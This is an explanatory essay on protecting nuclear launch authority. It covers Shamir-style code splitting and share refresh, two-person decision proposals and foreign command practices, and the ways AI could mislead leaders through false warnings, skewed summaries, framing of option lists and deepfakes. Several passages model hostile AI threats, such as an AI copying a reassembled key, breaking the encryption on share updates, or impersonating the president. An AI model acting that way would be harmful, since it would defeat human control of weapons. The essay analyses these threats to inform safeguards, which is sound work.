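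A small example uses only the numbers from 0 to 10. Larger numbers wrap round as on a clock with 11 hours, so 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1. The secret is 7. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line 7 + 5*x*. The first holder gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 12 and wraps to 1. The second gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 17 and wraps to 6, and the third gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 22 and wraps to 0. Any two of these shares are enough to recover the secret.

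The first and second holders see the line rise by 5 in one step, from 1 to 6. Going back one step from 1 gives −4, which wraps to 7, the secret. The first and third holders see a fall from 1 to 0 over two steps. On this clock a fall of 1 is the same as a rise of 10, or 5 a step, so they also get 7.

Suppose a thief has only the first holder's share and knows how the scheme works. The line passes through 1 at *x* = 1. A secret of 0 would mean a slope of 1, a secret of 7 would mean a slope of 5, and a secret of 10 would mean a slope of 2. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the slope was chosen at random, each secret is as likely as it was before the theft. More computing power would not help, so this part of the scheme has the same kind of guarantee as a one-time code. A real system would use a very large prime number instead of 11, so that guessing would also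 be hopeless.

A threshold of three uses a curve instead of a line, and higher thresholds use more complex curves. Shamir points out that senior people can have more shares than junior ones. A president with as many shares as the threshold would keep sole authority. Whether a president should need a second person to authorize a launch is a separate question.

*Nuclear Command and Control* gives a more elaborate example for a Britain whose prime minister has been assassinated. Any two cabinet ministers could arm a weapon, as could any three generals, or one minister with two generals. The code is a point on an axis. The designer draws a random line through that point and a random plane through the line, then gives each minister a point on the line and each general a point on the plane. Two ministers can work out the line, and the other groups can work out the plane. The line and the plane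 each cross the axis at the code. According to the textbook, nuclear planners helped inspire such mathematics. From the late 1970s they feared that a Soviet strike on the US leadership would leave the weapons intact but unusable, and they wanted a backup that let combinations of officials or commanders act together.

A threshold scheme protects a secret only until the holders combine their shares, because the whole secret then exists somewhere, if only briefly. Shamir imagined a company signing cheques with a device that rebuilds the key, uses it and destroys it. An AI in control of that device could copy the key without robbing or deceiving any of the holders. Later cryptographers found ways for holders to produce a joint digital signature without ever assembling the key. Using such a signature for launch orders would require silo equipment that checks signatures instead of comparing a received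 code with a stored one.

### Changing the shares but not the secret

Splitting a code protects it less well over time, because a patient intruder can steal one share this year and another three years later. Shamir suggested frequently dealing out fresh shares of the same secret, so that an intruder could not combine shares stolen from different sets. In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues worked out in *Proactive Secret Sharing* how the holders could renew the shares among themselves without anyone rebuilding the secret.

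The holders can change their shares without changing the secret by adding a second line that is zero at *x* = 0, where the first line gives the secret. In the example above, they can add 3*x*. The first adds 3 to a share of 1 and gets 4. The second adds 6 to 6, which makes 12 and wraps to 1. The third adds 9 to 0 and gets 9. The new shares, 4, 1 and 9, lie on the line 7 + 8*x*, so the secret is still 7.

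If a thief took the first holder's old share, 1, and now takes the second holder's new share, also 1, the line through them will be flat, and the thief will wrongly conclude that the secret is 1. The thief cannot correct the error without knowing how the shares changed.

The holders don't have to trust anyone to choose the 3, because each of them picks a random slope and sends the others the amounts to add. If the three slopes are 2, 4 and 8, they total 14, which wraps to 3. The holders then erase their old shares and their calculations. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the shares change weekly, an attacker has one week to break into enough places instead of five years.

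Changing the shares without changing the code combines rotation with splitting. Because the code in the weapon stays the same, this avoids the worst practical problem of rotation, which is that a crew may miss a change. The holders could refresh their shares every night while a submarine spent 70 days out of contact.

The method does not protect against theft of the complete code, either from the weapon's end or when the holders combine their shares, so the code would still need to change from time to time. It also works only if the holders erase their old shares. If they keep copies, a thief can collect a matching set years later, and as the Walker case showed, an audit cannot detect a copy.

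Herzberg and colleagues also require that the attacker control fewer than half the holders in any one period, and they count an intruder present during a refresh as present in the periods before and after it. They also assume that the attacker cannot break the encryption on the holders' messages to one another. This last assumption matters if the attacker is a very capable AI, because splitting a code is secure even against unlimited computing power, but the encryption is not. Exchanging the updates by a perfectly secret route, such as courier, would keep the refresh secret even from such an attacker, but would make nightly changes impractical for holders who are far apart.

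### Reaching enough of the holders

The drawback of splitting a code is that a genuine order may fail because a holder is missing. Suppose the command centre can reach each holder 90% of the time, and an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each one. If each holder is reached or compromised independently of the others, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Command centre reaches enough holders | Attacker compromises enough holders |
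|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 1% |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.001% |

Splitting a code between two people and requiring both shares makes theft a hundred times less likely than with one holder, but it nearly doubles the chance that a genuine order fails, from 10% to 19%. Adding a third holder while still requiring only two shares cuts that failure rate to 2.8%. The risk of theft triples, because an attacker can now choose among three pairs, but it remains far below the risk with one holder. Requiring three of five shares lowers both risks further. Shamir recommends setting the threshold at just over half the holders, as in these last two schemes, because the system then survives the loss of nearly half the shares and the theft of nearly half.

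According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, militaries typically split a code so that any two members of a larger group can use it together, and make the group large enough that two will still be able to act after combat losses. This safeguard can fail if a commander dies and a deputy inherits the commander's share while keeping their own, because one person then has both shares needed.

A figure of 90% also means little without a deadline. Officials who can almost always be reached within a day may be much harder to reach in the roughly six minutes that Blair estimates a president would have to decide. Missile crews, by contrast, are always at their posts, which is one reason the two-person rule works in a launch centre and would be harder to apply to a scattered group of officials.

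The calculation would also change in war, because a single strike could cut off all the holders at once. If the chance of that is 5%, adding spare holders cannot raise the chance of success above 95%.

### When the holders fail together

The same problem affects the other column of the table. Multiplying small probabilities gives impressive results only if the failures are independent.

*Nuclear Command and Control* warns against multiplying individual error rates to estimate how often several checkers will all miss an error, because their misses can share a cause. Suppose each of five people misses an error one time in ten. If their misses were independent, all five would miss it only one time in 100,000. But if a fifth of each person's misses come from a cause that affects everyone, such as a wrong entry on a form they all use, all five will miss it about 2% of the time, which is 2,000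 times as often. Under the same assumptions, two checkers would both miss it about 2.7% of the time, and 50 would still all miss it 2% of the time.

On 30 August 2007, a US Air Force B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles under its wings. None should have had a nuclear warhead, but six did. Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, according to Senator Carl Levin at the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

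The error began with paperwork. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot decided to send a different set of six missiles, whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews worked from each day, which still listed the original set. Nobody had removed the warheads from those missiles.

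Four groups should have caught the mistake. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly. The crew that towed them to the aircraft, the crew chief who accepted them and the airmen who flew them were each supposed to check again, but none did so as the rules required. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that an officer from the B-52 inspected only one of the two sets of missiles, the harmless one.

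These failures had much in common. All the crews thought they were handling missiles without warheads. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work started, but over the years crews had got used to hitching up the trailer during it. The Air Force had stopped using signed handovers with serial numbers for bomber weapons. The Defense Science Board interviewed other crews and found that some did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload required looking at it.

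Anderson concludes that people take less care when they can rely on others. If he is right, the 2% in the example above is too optimistic, because it depends on the others staying as careful when a checker is added. Someone who knows that three more people will check a missile has less reason to check it carefully.

The Minot incident is weaker evidence about launches than about checking in general. The crews believed they were doing a routine job with inert missiles, and officers who receive a launch order will hardly be so casual. No one came close to detonating a warhead, either. The checks also worked in the end, when a convoy crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads nine hours after the aircraft landed. That crew was from a different base and had not picked up Minot's habits, which may be why its check was more useful than another check at Minot would have been.

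An AI could also lead several code holders to make the same mistake. Suppose five officials each hold a share of a launch code, and each decides whether to release it after reading a summary of the crisis from the same software. If the summary is wrong, all five may release their shares in good faith and according to procedure. The scheme would count these as five independent judgements, even though they all relied on the same faulty summary. An ordinary software error could cause this, even if the AI wasn't hostile.

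Theft can have a common cause too. If the shares are on five computers with the same operating system, one flaw may expose them all. In the three-of-five arrangement, suppose a tenth of the 1% risk to each holder comes from something that would compromise everyone. The chance that the attacker gets enough shares then rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. Adding more holders who share that risk barely reduces it.

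The same event does not always mislead everyone who experiences it. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, he needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused, even though he had heard the same explosions as the other two. If the rule had required only the captain's decision, Savitsky could have fired despite Arkhipov's objection.

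The armed forces already guard against common-cause errors in their sensors by asking for confirmation from two that work on different physical principles. Code holders could likewise use different equipment and get their information by different routes, and at least one could have a source that no shared AI system had filtered. But separate inquiries take time. A slowly developing war might allow days for them, while under launch on warning the whole group would have the same six minutes as the president.

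## The case for requiring more than one person to decide

Splitting the launch codes does not help if a genuine order is a mistake. In the United States, people below the president must act together to carry out the order. They check whether it is authentic, but it is not their job to judge whether it is wise.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to order a launch, which is legal and political, from the ability to carry one out, which is physical. The United States divides the ability among many people but leaves the authority with one person. Some lawmakers, scholars and Nobel laureates want to divide the authority as well.

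### Who could refuse an order

American service members must refuse an unlawful order, but they may assume that an order is lawful unless it is "patently illegal", according to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*. Disobeying a lawful order in wartime can carry the death penalty. The Federation of American Scientists notes that missile crews receive no explanation with an order, so they have no basis for judging it. A few refusals would not stop a launch either, because it takes only two votes. A squadron with five crews of two would still fire its missiles if six officers refused. A submarine captain may be better able to object. Lewis and Tertrais report that at least one has said he would insist on confirmation and a reason if a launch order came in peacetime.

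The officers who take the president's call, and the head of Strategic Command, would know enough to question the order. Robert Kehler, a general who once held the post, told the Federation that if a president had called unexpectedly, he would first have wanted to know why they were discussing nuclear weapons. He found it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order. Greg Weaver, another former official, worried more about a president who became erratic during a war, when the law allows much more. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans.

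Such a judgement depends on accurate facts. If software wrongly reported that Russia was about to attack, even a careful lawyer might approve a disastrous strike.

Senior officials have sometimes improvised a second check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, feared that President Nixon was unstable and told officers to clear any launch order with him or the secretary of state. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any such order. According to the Federation, officers would have had no duty to follow either instruction.

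### Proposals for a second consent

In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met in Chicago and called on every nuclear-armed state to adopt a two-person rule for decisions as well as for launches. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks that "at least two individuals are involved in any decision" to use nuclear force. It does not name the second person, and "involved" could mean anything from holding a veto to being present. The declaration justifies the rule by human fallibility, and recommends stronger human control and more time to check information to address the fallibility of AI.

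Betts and Waxman (2017), two professors at Columbia University, propose a more detailed plan in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*. The defence secretary would have to certify that an order really came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Either could delegate the task. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". The plan is meant to restrain a rash president, reassure officers who might otherwise refuse a genuine order, and catch a false order sent by hackers or an unhinged aide.

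Sources disagree about whether the defence secretary already confirms launch orders. According to the Brookings sheet, the secretary or another official generally would. Blair, in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, says the secretary has no role except to advise if asked. William Perry, a former defence secretary, also says an order can bypass the secretary, so Blair is probably right.

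One of Betts and Waxman's officials would vouch for the order's source and the other for its legality, but neither would judge whether the order was wise. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair described a more demanding version in which the attorney general would also have to certify that no alternative to the strike would be sufficient.

Two bills in the current Congress would restrict first use, meaning a US nuclear strike before anyone has used nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* in January 2025, and Representative Ted Lieu sponsors the House version. The act would ban federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared a war and expressly authorised the strike. Congress has not declared war since the Second World War, so in practice this would come close to banning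 first use. Blair saw a weakness in requiring a declaration of war, because a war might last for years before the president made an ill-judged decision to use nuclear weapons. Requiring express authorisation as well reduces that risk but does not remove it, because Congress could authorise a strike at the start of a war and leave the timing to the president.

Representative Scott Peters's bill would require less. According to Congress.wiki's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (2025), the defence secretary would have to certify to congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the president's decision was valid and legal. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) exempts a declared war, a response to a nuclear attack and a "launch-on-warning scenario".

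The two bills treat launch on warning in opposite ways. Markey's bill counts a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike". On a plain reading, missiles still in the air would not meet that test. The definition also gives those two officials a part in retaliation, because the president could not lawfully retaliate until both had confirmed the attack.

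| Proposal | Applies to a first strike? | Applies when missiles are on their way? | Applies after a nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Betts and Waxman | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Markey's bill | Yes | Yes, on a plain reading | Only the two officials' confirmation |
| Peters's bill | Yes, unless Congress has declared war | No | No |

The Congressional Research Service also lists bills that would rule out first use altogether, and one that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. But ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022) shows that the notification bill dates from September 2022, so it lapsed with an earlier Congress. Peters's bill is the nearest current equivalent, since its certificate would go to congressional leaders. Neither his bill nor Markey's has become law, and both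 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### The case for leaving the decision to the president

The strongest practical objection is the lack of time. Somebody would have to reach a second person, brief them and get their agreement within the few minutes a president would have under attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, people on both sides of the debate accept that a president could not seek approval from Congress or other officials in that time.

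The second person might also be dead or out of reach. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the country could then be unable to respond to an attack, and that the same would happen if the two people disagreed. Naming deputies would help if an official were missing, as having spare holders does for a split code, but it would not settle a disagreement.

Choosing the second person is also hard. A defence secretary owes the job to the president and may be unwilling to resist. A more independent official would be a better check, but would be unelected and have a veto over an elected leader. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) argued at a hearing on launch authority that nuclear weapons must be under political control, so only the elected president may order their use.

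The Constitution may not allow a law requiring a second person's consent to a launch. It makes the president commander in chief, but gives Congress the power to declare war and make rules for the armed forces. Brookings reports that most legal experts think Congress decides how to organise and equip the military while the president makes tactical decisions, though the boundary is unclear. A law about who must approve a launch would be close to that boundary. Betts and Waxman anticipate this objection and reply that their plan would help ensure that officers properly carry out the president's commands.

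Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist, thinks the greatest harm would be to deterrence. In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019), she argues that an enemy that doubted America could respond in time might be tempted to strike first, and that allies who lost confidence in American protection might build their own weapons. She doubts that any president could get Congress to authorise a nuclear strike, however long the debate lasted. She would rather have presidents rehearse such decisions and have defence and legal officials consult Congress in peacetime. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, adds that the existing system has helped to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

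Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, found no evidence that adversaries take a nuclear threat less seriously when the country making it decides collectively. This is weak evidence, because no collective system has had to respond to a nuclear attack, but the claim that they do has no better support. Lewis and Tertrais propose that Congress require the president, if time allows, to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without giving any of them a veto. A missing official then couldn't prevent a launch, but a determined president could hear all three and ignore them.

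Defenders of the present system also say that presidents can already wait for better information instead of launching on warning, because submarines are at sea and bombers can leave their bases early. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation but tell the military to carry it out later. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because of its effect on deterrence and allies.

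These options give a president the ability to wait, but a frightened president might not use it. They also weaken the objection that there is no time to consult a second person, because if the country can safely wait for the president to learn more, it can often wait for that consultation too.

### Striking first and striking back

The objections are much weaker for first use. Kehler told the Federation that when the president starts the discussion, there is no deadline set by incoming missiles, so the command centre can ask questions and call in advisers. If a conventional war is going badly and the president is considering a nuclear strike, taking an hour to find the defence secretary would rarely matter. The main exception is when a president wants to strike because an enemy seems about to. Delay might then be dangerous, but the decision would also depend on a guess about what the enemy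 intended.

After nuclear weapons have exploded on American soil, there is little doubt that an attack has happened, and the response need not be immediate. But the second person may have died, so a rule that worked well for first use could leave nobody with the authority to retaliate.

The line between first and second use can be unclear. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, counts as second use a nuclear response to a chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack so large that it threatens the state's survival. Under a definition that broad, officials could spend a crisis arguing about whether the president needed consent.

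Launch on warning is the hardest case because a launch meant as retaliation would be a first strike if the warning were false. Peters's bill exempts launch on warning, and Betts and Waxman's plan probably does too, so the president could still decide alone how to respond to a false alarm from a faulty satellite or an AI.

### Who decides in other countries

Other nuclear states show how a shared decision might work, though much of what is known about their procedures is unofficial. The table is based mainly on Lewis and Tertrais's 2019 comparison.

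| State | Who decides, officially | What is reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the general staff may each have to take part |
| France | The president | The head of the president's military staff enters a code to authenticate the order |
| Britain | The prime minister | Two officials, one civilian and one military, help to authenticate it |
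| China | The Central Military Commission | Its chairman, Xi Jinping, probably decides alone |
| India | The prime minister | The national security adviser may authenticate the order |
| Pakistan | A committee of civilian and military leaders | They seek consensus, but a majority is enough |
| Israel | No official account | The prime minister needs at least one other person, probably the defence minister |
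| North Korea | The supreme leader | Senior officers may take part |

Most of the additional people in the table seem to confirm the order without judging it. France goes further than most, with a separate chain of security staff who check that the forces carry out exactly what the president ordered. But the president does not have to consult anyone first. One historian suggested that Britain's chief of the defence staff had to add his own codes to the prime minister's, but former officials firmly deny this.

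Russia may be an exception. Blair wrote that until 1991 the president and the defence minister sent separate codes, which the chief of the general staff combined with a third. If the same is true today, any of the three could block a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* says the system is designed to prevent one person from issuing the command, but that it is unclear whether all three must agree.

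On paper, Pakistan had the clearest rule requiring a collective decision, and a former official said that it also divided the code that enables its weapons among three people. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment changed its command structure. Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says that the army chief now has full command of the division that manages the nuclear stockpile. *Pakistan Army*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), adds that a new commander oversees the country's nuclear command and reports through the army. An Asia Times article calls the changes housekeeping and maintains that civilians still have the final say. Both views could be right, because civilians may keep the authority to order a launch while the army gains more control over the ability to carry one out.

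### When both people read the same summary

Requiring a second person to decide would make it harder for an AI to impersonate the president. Under Betts and Waxman's plan, an AI that had copied the president's voice and stolen the identification codes would also have to fool the defence secretary, who could call an aide in the president's room to check.

But this works only if the order cannot go out without the second person. The two bills rely on a ban on spending, and Betts and Waxman do not explain how their certificates would physically hold back an order. Missile crews would obey a correctly coded message even if the defence secretary knew nothing about it. A threshold scheme could enforce the requirement by giving the president and the second official one share each of the code that unlocks the missiles, so that the command centre could not send a working order without both shares.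 The drawback is that a missing official would make a launch physically impossible, not just unlawful.

Protecting against a mistaken order is harder. Dumbacher considers false information the main risk that AI poses to nuclear systems. The Belfer Center's *80th Anniversary of the Trinity Test* defends the laureates' recommendations, including the two-person rule, as "pragmatic firebreaks" against machine error and other dangers. A second person protects against such an error only if it does not reach both people.

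Suppose an AI reports that a rival has moved its missiles out of their bases and is about to fire. A second official with separate advisers might look at the original satellite pictures, speak to commanders in the region or telephone the rival government, and learn that the missiles are on an exercise. An official who joins the president's conference call and reads the same summary will probably make the same mistake as the president, just as several code holders would. The president might also feel surer because a second person agreed, despite having no new evidence. A person with the same information can still reach a different conclusion, as Arkhipov did aboard the B-59, but relying on that would be unwise.

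Separate inquiries are realistic for most first strikes, when the second official may have hours or days, but barely possible under launch on warning. The laureates called for more time to decide as well as a two-person rule, and British Pugwash's *Rome Declaration*, on AI and nuclear weapons, urges states to abandon launch on warning.

Markey's bill would have a similar effect, since the president would have to wait for two officials to confirm an actual nuclear strike. An AI could fake a warning much more easily than a nuclear explosion. But the president could not respond until a nuclear weapon had struck the United States or an ally, and supporters of launch on warning want to keep the option of firing before then.

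## The case that codes protect the wrong point

Changing or splitting the launch codes does not prevent a mistaken order, because the president gives that order with valid codes. Several writers on nuclear policy think AI is more likely to cause a war by misleading or rushing a president into such an order than by obtaining the codes.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could start a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm. It could flood leaders with information during a crisis and worsen the errors of judgement people already make. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think that keeping AI from taking control of the weapons does little to prevent an unintended launch. They warn that a promise to keep humans in the loop will offer "little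 more than an illusion of safety" unless governments also measure and limit the risk. Shanahan worries most that leaders will be falsely confident in a picture of events that AI has distorted.

The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* presents people, not AI, as the danger. Slovic and Lin would probably agree, since they argue that human error does the damage and AI makes it worse.

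Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But a president's understanding of a crisis comes largely from intelligence analysis.

The history of close calls supports these writers, since the best-known cases began with faulty equipment or misread signals, not stolen codes. But the codes may be the reason nobody has launched a weapon with a stolen code.

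### Five missiles that did not exist

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Its computers gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

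Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, though it was probably too early for it to detect any missiles. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, and thought colleagues with purely military training would have reported one.

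Better launch codes would have made no difference that night, because any order to retaliate would have been genuine. Even if the satellites' messages had carried codes to prove that nobody had forged them, the false alarm would have passed the check, because it really did come from the satellites.

The incident shows that a person can reject a high-confidence warning by using knowledge that the machine lacks. It is much weaker evidence that people generally will, because it is a single case and Petrov doubted that others would have done the same. The historical record is also biased towards false alarms that ended safely, since one that everyone believed might have left few people to record it. It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radar whatever he told them.

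Petrov doubted the warning system partly because it was new. An officer whose system had been right for 20 years would find it harder to decide within a few minutes that an alert was false. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The review found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

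### Why most alarms are false

AI trained to recognise sunlight on clouds might have discarded the warning before Petrov saw it, and both Agahi and Shanahan think AI could improve early warning. This is a serious advantage, because a false alarm cannot mislead a president who never receives it. But in peacetime even a very good warning system will probably raise more false alarms than real ones, because nuclear attacks are so rare.

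Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days there would be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to only 9%. In a grave crisis, when the risk of attack might be one in a thousand each day, the same alarm would be far more likely to be real.

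| Chance of an attack on a given day | Alarm is real, if false alarms come one day in 10,000 | Alarm is real, if false alarms come one day in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 9% |
| One in a thousand | 91% | 99% |

The president's existing beliefs about the enemy therefore matter as much as the quality of the sensors. If a misleading AI summary has persuaded the president during a calm period that an enemy is about to attack, an alarm with a 1% chance of being real will seem to have a 91% chance. Neither the summary nor the alarm alone would be likely to cause a launch. Shanahan warns of errors that spread through connected systems in this way.

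Saltini and Pan borrow a method from the regulation of nuclear power stations, the event tree, to estimate such risks. Analysts start with one failure and calculate the chance that every later safeguard fails too. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI invents data that show a threat. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may catch the error by checking what the sensors recorded. If neither happens, the false data become the basis for recommending a strike.

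Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the method. Suppose an AI raises one false alarm a year, backup systems miss 1% of false alarms, operators miss 5% of those that get through, and leaders act on 10% of those that reach them. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit of 1 in 10 million that Saltini and Pan suggest. If operators check the alarms with the same software that raised them, and so catch nothing, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A stronger launch code would not change either figure. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to estimate such probabilities with confidence.

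### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

AI can also mislead people by making an uncertain finding look settled. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had begun planning to act on it. According to Schuler's (2026) summary of their investigation, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

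An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made readers think the report was ordinary analysis.

One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) presents it as a real doomsday scenario that the technology industry has neglected in favour of imaginary ones. That probably overstates the danger. The sources are anonymous, there is no sign that anyone was considering nuclear weapons, and boarding a ship is many steps short of a nuclear exchange. People also caught the error, but they did so by going back to the original intelligence, and a president facing a launch-on-warning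 decision would have almost no time for that.

People make such mistakes without AI too. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search in a Saudi port found none. The 2026 error stands out for how little work it took, since one analyst with a chatbot could produce a finished report.

A summary can overstate a threat even when every fact behind it is right. Slovic and Lin imagine a military exercise in which an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a possible sign of attack preparations. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the launchers have moved, and there is a 30% chance that such a movement means an attack is coming. On this evidence, the chance of an attack is less than 29%. A summary headed "Attack preparations: high confidence"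 would wrongly apply the 95% to the preparations instead of the movement. An officer who later checked the president's identification code would have no way of noticing the mistake.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear planning. Such a rule might have made readers of the ship report more careful. But he points out that AI output from non-nuclear work can enter nuclear planning without attribution. A label on the original report might be lost before its conclusion reached a president.

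### What goes on the list

A president chooses from a list of options, so whoever draws up the list has some influence over the choice. Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults in which changing the list changed the answers. The experiment did not involve AI, and participants had explicit estimates of the deaths.

Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They chose between continuing it and striking a major Iranian city with a nuclear weapon, which would end the war sooner and without further American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to the ground war. In a separate group told it would kill 2 million, 27.6% preferred it. A death toll 20 times higher reduced support by only four percentage points. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning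 that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

The researchers then asked participants to decide again with both strikes side by side, which made the smaller one look moderate. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40%.

Software that proposed options to a president could have the same effect by including one very extreme strike. It might also leave out a peaceful option. If it listed three kinds of strike but not waiting for radar confirmation, a hurried president might pick a strike, and the code would confirm only that the president had picked it.

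The survey respondents were not presidents, and no lives depended on their answers. Human planners can also draw up a bad list of options, and an AI might add a sensible one that tired staff had overlooked. But the experiment weakens the argument that more accurate AI would solve the problem. Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information alone cannot make leaders give enough weight to the suffering behind the numbers.

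### Less time to think

AI can process warning data faster than people can, which should give a president more time to decide. If software cut the assessment of an attack from four minutes to one and nothing else changed, the president would have nine minutes to decide instead of six.

The president might never get those three minutes, because the military could shorten the whole procedure or staff could fill the time with more updates. Slovic and Lin argue that warnings, images and reports can already arrive faster than people can take them in. Saltini and Pan worry that AI will work too fast for people to supervise, though they add that operators who distrust it may hesitate when speed is critical.

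AI could also hurry leaders by making them afraid to wait. Submarines allow a president to delay because an enemy can't easily find them. Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably track submarines and mobile missile launchers, a country might lose confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike. It would then have a stronger reason to fire them early. The same could happen if an overconfident intelligence report wrongly convinced the president that the enemy could find the submarines.

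Using the existing codes takes too little time to slow a hasty decision. A code that took an hour to check would give everyone time to think, but so would an hour's wait without a code. Either delay would rule out launch on warning.

### Forged voices

Codes offer some protection against forged evidence, depending on whom the forger is trying to deceive. If an AI imitates the president's voice in a call to the Pentagon's command centre, the duty officer will still ask for the identification code. But if it imitates a foreign leader's voice in a recording that reaches the president, the codes don't help, because the president may believe the recording and give a genuine order.

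Shanahan expects adversaries to attempt this kind of deception. They could use deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or videos, to invent statements by political or military leaders during a crisis. They could also use language models to write disinformation aimed at strategic warning indicators, public opinion or the military's internal communications.

Governments could put authentication codes on the official messages they send one another, so that a president could check whether a threat had really come from Beijing. But leaked recordings and intercepted calls don't come with codes, and intelligence agencies value them because the speakers didn't know anyone was listening. A code also wouldn't show whether a genuine threat was a bluff.

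### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Many of these dangers depend on automation bias. Researchers have measured it in a military task, though a much simpler one than deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

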